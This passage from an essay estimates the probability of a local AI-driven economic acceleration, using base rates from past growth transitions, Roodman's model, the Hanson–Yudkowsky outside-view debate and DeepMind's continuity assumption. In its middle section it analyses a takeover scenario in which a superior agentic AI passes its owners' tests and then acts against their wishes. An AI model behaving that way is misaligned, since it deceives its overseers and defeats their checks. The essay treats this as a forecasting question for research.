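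By the four measurements, only humans went from a small share to most of the total, so 40% is a fair reading if "local" means that one group ends up with most of the world. Britain grew faster than everyone else for more than a century but never passed a tenth of world output, so the 60% figure applies to the weaker claim that one small part will speed up well before the rest. Neither figure applies to a single AI firm, because no single organisation led any of the three accelerations. If "local" means confined to one organisation, the count is zero out of three and the probability is again 20%.

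That 20% comes almost entirely from the starting assumption. A more general form of the rule is (*s* + *a*) / (*n* + *a* + *b*), with *a* imaginary local cases and *b* imaginary non-local ones. Someone who initially thinks that 1% of accelerations are local, and gives this opinion the same weight of two cases, has *a* = 0.02 and *b* = 1.98. For zero, one and two local cases out of three, that person gets 0.4%, 20% and 40%. Three cases are too few to bring people with such different starting assumptions into agreement. Even with Laplace's assumption that *a* = *b* = 1, and no local cases among the three, the 95% upper limit on the long-run frequency is 53%.

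### Whether it happens, and whether it is local

The patents seem to settle the matter, but they answer a different question. The chance of a local acceleration is a product:

P(local acceleration) = P(acceleration) × P(local, if there is an acceleration).

Hardly any patented invention has sped up the world economy, so we can't tell from patents whether accelerations tend to be local. Patents do bear on the first factor, because they show that any particular invention, including any particular idea in AI, is very unlikely to start a new era of growth. But people will make millions more inventions, and one of them might start such an era.

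Hanson thinks the first factor is large. In his 2023 post on Overcoming Bias, he expects that, if past trends continue, the world economy will enter another transition in the next few centuries, most likely because of AI. He thinks the transition would last about a decade, after which the economy might double every few months or faster. He also grants that, in a sense, each earlier revolution probably came from a single underlying innovation, but he objects to the second factor.

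A rough calculation supports him on the first. Humanity's population or output has doubled about 23 times in two million years: 8.6 times during the hunting era, 8 times during the farming era and 6.6 times between 1820 and 2019. The growth mode changed twice, so Laplace's rule gives a (2 + 1) / (23 + 2), or 12%, chance of a change per doubling. A century at the present rate would bring six or seven doublings, which makes the odds of another acceleration in that time about even.

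The estimate depends heavily on the unit of time. Two changes in 20,000 centuries give a chance of only about one in 7,000 for the next century. Doublings of output seem a better unit, because a larger and faster-growing economy tries more new things each year, but choosing them is already a judgement about causes. An Open Philanthropy report on explosive growth argues that 120 years of steady growth is too little evidence to rule out another increase in the growth rate. World output has doubled only about five times since 1900, fewer than in either the hunting era or the farming era.

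If the odds of an acceleration within a century are even, and the chance that it would be local is 20%, 40% or 60%, the probability of a local acceleration in that period is 10%, 20% or 30%. Published estimates of the chance of an acceleration vary considerably. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, reviews several of them. The median forecast in a 2018 survey of economists was 2% annual world growth up to 2100, while Erdil and Besiroglu in 2023 put even odds on AI making growth roughly ten times as fast by then.

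In the original debate, Hanson gave a probability of under 1%, far lower than these percentages, for a much more specific event. Besides a key innovation that one venture keeps to itself, the feared scenario needs four other conditions, which he lists in a 2023 post. The system must be far smarter than its rivals in almost every important area, and it must be able to manage its own enormous internal coordination problems. It must be an agent with its own plans and goals instead of a tool. After passing its owners' tests, it must also behave in ways almost completely at odds with their wishes. If a local acceleration had a 20% chance and each of those four conditions had a 50% chance, the whole scenario would have about a 1% chance.

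Multiplying the probabilities like this probably makes the outcome look too unlikely, because the conditions may well be correlated. For example, a system clever enough to outdo all its rivals is more likely to be good at coordinating itself. A local acceleration also doesn't need the last two conditions, since an obedient tool could make its owner's economy grow just as fast.

### Were there three accelerations?

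All of this assumes that one can count accelerations. David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a model in which growth speeds up continuously as the economy gets larger. Without its random part, the model is

growth rate = *c* × *Y*^*B*,

where *Y* is world output. If *B* is zero, growth is steady. If *B* is above zero, a larger economy grows faster, and output reaches infinity at a definite date. Roodman estimates *B* at about 0.55, so an economy ten times as large grows about 3.5 times as fast. The random part lets shocks such as the Black Death change everything that follows.

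Roodman fitted a model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. The model's median date for infinite output is 2047. He takes this as a sign that the model must fail somewhere, perhaps because people take time to adopt innovations or because natural resources run short. But the model fits the past well, and on a suitably rescaled graph, farming and industry appear as small variations in one long rise. If that is right, there are no separate events to count when applying Laplace's rule.

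Roodman's own test suggests that there was at least one break in the pattern of growth. He fitted the model to data up to 1700 and simulated many possible histories from there. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of them. When he added the 1820 figure and tried again, output in 1870 was also surprisingly high, and so was output in 1913. If the model were right, the chance of output falling in the top tenth of simulations at any three given dates in a row would be one in a thousand. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. Growth since 1990, however, has been slower than the model predicted.

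So industrialisation looks like a real event even to someone who starts by assuming continuous acceleration. The model provides little evidence about farming or human origins. Roodman's series begins at about the time farming does, has its second figure 5,000 years later, and does not cover human origins. With industrialisation as the only case, Laplace's rule gives a 33% probability of a local acceleration if industrialisation was not local, and 67% if it was.

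The researcher Ben Garfinkel doubts that the early data can support either picture. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* examines the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 claim that growth has risen in proportion to the size of the economy. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. He found almost no evidence that the Industrial Revolution continued an earlier trend, and thinks a one-off change fits at least as well. He concludes that we are largely ignorant about growth before modern times, and have less reason to expect a future explosion in growth than the smooth curves suggest.

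Christiano agreed with much of this in his reply to Garfinkel, but noted that the evidence for growth speeding up between the start of farming and 1500 could disappear if the estimate of world population in AD 1 were wrong by a factor of 1.5. If population tripled between AD 1 and 1500, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it 1,500-fold. The usual estimates put that earlier increase at about fiftyfold, so growth must have sped up. If population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase, which is much closer to the usual estimates and leaves little acceleration to explain.

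But Christiano thought that people who discard bad data should return to whatever seemed likely beforehand, and that continuous acceleration is the simpler idea. A curve made of three exponentials has more adjustable numbers, and he thought it was a terrible fit to the data after 1500, which are better. Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, also leans towards continuous acceleration but calls the fit ambiguous.

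The shape of the growth curve is also indirect evidence about whether accelerations are local. World growth is the average of its parts' growth, weighted by size. Christiano suggested that a sudden jump in the total appears when a smaller group has been outpacing everyone else for some time, unnoticed because it was small. He gave the example of an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two. Once it reached 10% of the total, it would add about five percentage points to world growth, and a year or two later about ten.

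Hanson needs sharp breaks to have three events to count, but a small, fast-growing sector would produce such breaks. He can still answer that the sector grew by taking in outsiders, but world totals can't show whether it did.

### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky objects to estimating a probability from a record like this one. In a mailing list message, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), he wrote that an outside view needs past cases that are close to repeated draws from one distribution, and a class so obvious that nobody has to construct it. Hanson had argued that comparisons can be useful without meeting such a strict condition. For example, one could collect predictions of supposedly unprecedented events and see how many came true. Yudkowsky answered that anyone who picks that class already has a good idea of what it will contain, and asked why one shouldn't use predictions by people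 whose names end in N instead.

*“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) contains his fuller argument. The outside view's reputation comes from experiments on everyday plans. People who described in detail how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who made no such plans expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Asking them when they had finished the previous year would have given a better estimate than detailed planning, because one Christmas is much like another. The growth transitions differ far more from each other, and from self-improving AI, than one Christmas differs from the next.

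Yudkowsky also pointed out that any outcome would make somebody's reference class look right afterwards. If one AI takes off alone, people will compare it to the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up, they will compare it to farming, and if nothing happens, to failed doomsday prophecies. He would rather reason about causes, even though the resulting predictions are vague.

Hanson replied in the comments that he had offered many other arguments and had never tried to end the discussion with a base rate. He thinks inside and outside views differ in degree, and that what matters is how well people have tested the concepts they use. In his 2013 post, he wrote that until AI is visibly and substantially improving itself, studies of past growth should shape how people think about AI more than ideas about AI should shape how people think about past growth.

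He added that the three accelerations seem to have come mainly from better ways to share innovations. If he is right, that is a stronger reason to doubt a local acceleration than the count of three cases, because a group that shares with nobody would gain little from better ways to share. It is also the kind of causal claim Yudkowsky asks for. It fits early humans, who shared knowledge within their own species, but fits industrial Britain less well, because Britain had laws against exporting machines.

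Critics of Hanson's 2023 restatement mostly repeated Yudkowsky's complaint in new forms. One said Hanson had not given a rule for when trends in economic growth apply. The critic argued that there must be one, because everybody would use physics rather than those trends to judge whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would kill all of humanity. Another said that three data points leave enormous room for error. Hanson replied to one of them that anyone who calls historical rates arbitrary should offer another basis for an estimate, and that a scenario with several unlikely assumptions needs more support than logical possibility.

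A third critic disputed the history. He estimated that humans began as a few thousand individuals in East Africa, farming began with at most a million people in Mesopotamia, and industry began with a few million in Britain, and that each then took over the world. Farming had many separate origins, which weakens his second example. He also noted that the AI industry, measured by its workers, capital, energy and land, is already comparable to those starting groups or larger, so an acceleration confined to the whole industry would not be unusually local.

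Neither method has a good record with unprecedented events. Shah and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI made before 2015, in which the experts contradicted one another and did not do distinguishably better than non-experts. That supports Hanson's distrust of untested concepts, although those predictions were about dates. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who helped to develop the outside view, suggested in an interview quoted in *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) that an expert would compare several reference classes. If their answers roughly agree, he said, the forecast is probably about right. If they disagree, as answers ranging from 20% to 75% clearly do, the forecaster needs to think more.

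### The rarity of large jumps

Google DeepMind's safety plan relies on a different kind of base rate. Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI abilities will not jump far ahead when the inputs (computing power, data and research effort) rise gradually. This assumption lets them test safety methods on each generation of models before the next one arrives, without having to prepare now for arbitrarily powerful systems.

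Shah and colleagues expect large jumps to be rare wherever many people are trying to improve something, because the work divides into many smaller problems. If progress needs all of them solved, the unsolved problems soon limit the gains from a breakthrough on one. If the solutions can replace one another, progress is the sum of many partly independent contributions, and the sum varies proportionally less than each contribution. With a hundred equal and independent contributions, the total varies only a tenth as much, relative to its size, as each one does. Researchers also tend to make the easy gains first. As evidence, Shah and colleagues cite the AI Impacts survey of technical records, which searched extensively for large jumps and found few.

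If the value of innovations has as heavy a tail as some of the patent data suggest, adding more contributions does little to smooth progress, which weakens the argument about sums. The evidence from AI is more reassuring. In one study that Shah and colleagues cite, researchers could predict average scores on broad tests to within 20 percentage points for models trained with ten times as much computing power.

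Even a perfect record of continuity would be little evidence about whether an acceleration is local, because the continuity assumption compares progress with inputs and does not limit progress per year. If AI systems take over AI research, Shah and colleagues see a significant chance of a large jump in progress as measured by calendar time. They would still call it continuous, because research effort would have jumped as well. If only one laboratory had automated its research, it could pull far ahead of all the others while its own progress remained continuous.

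Shah and colleagues also allow that the base rate might not apply after a sufficiently large paradigm shift, which could create a new set of problems and a different rate of progress. They consider this unlikely while so much money and expertise is invested in current methods, and say they would have to rethink their whole approach if it happened. They think a radically new training technique within the current paradigm could also bring a sudden improvement, though they doubt it will. Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI finds a much better way to build minds, would arguably fall under one of these exceptions, so the rarity of past jumps is least useful for judging the case he fears most.
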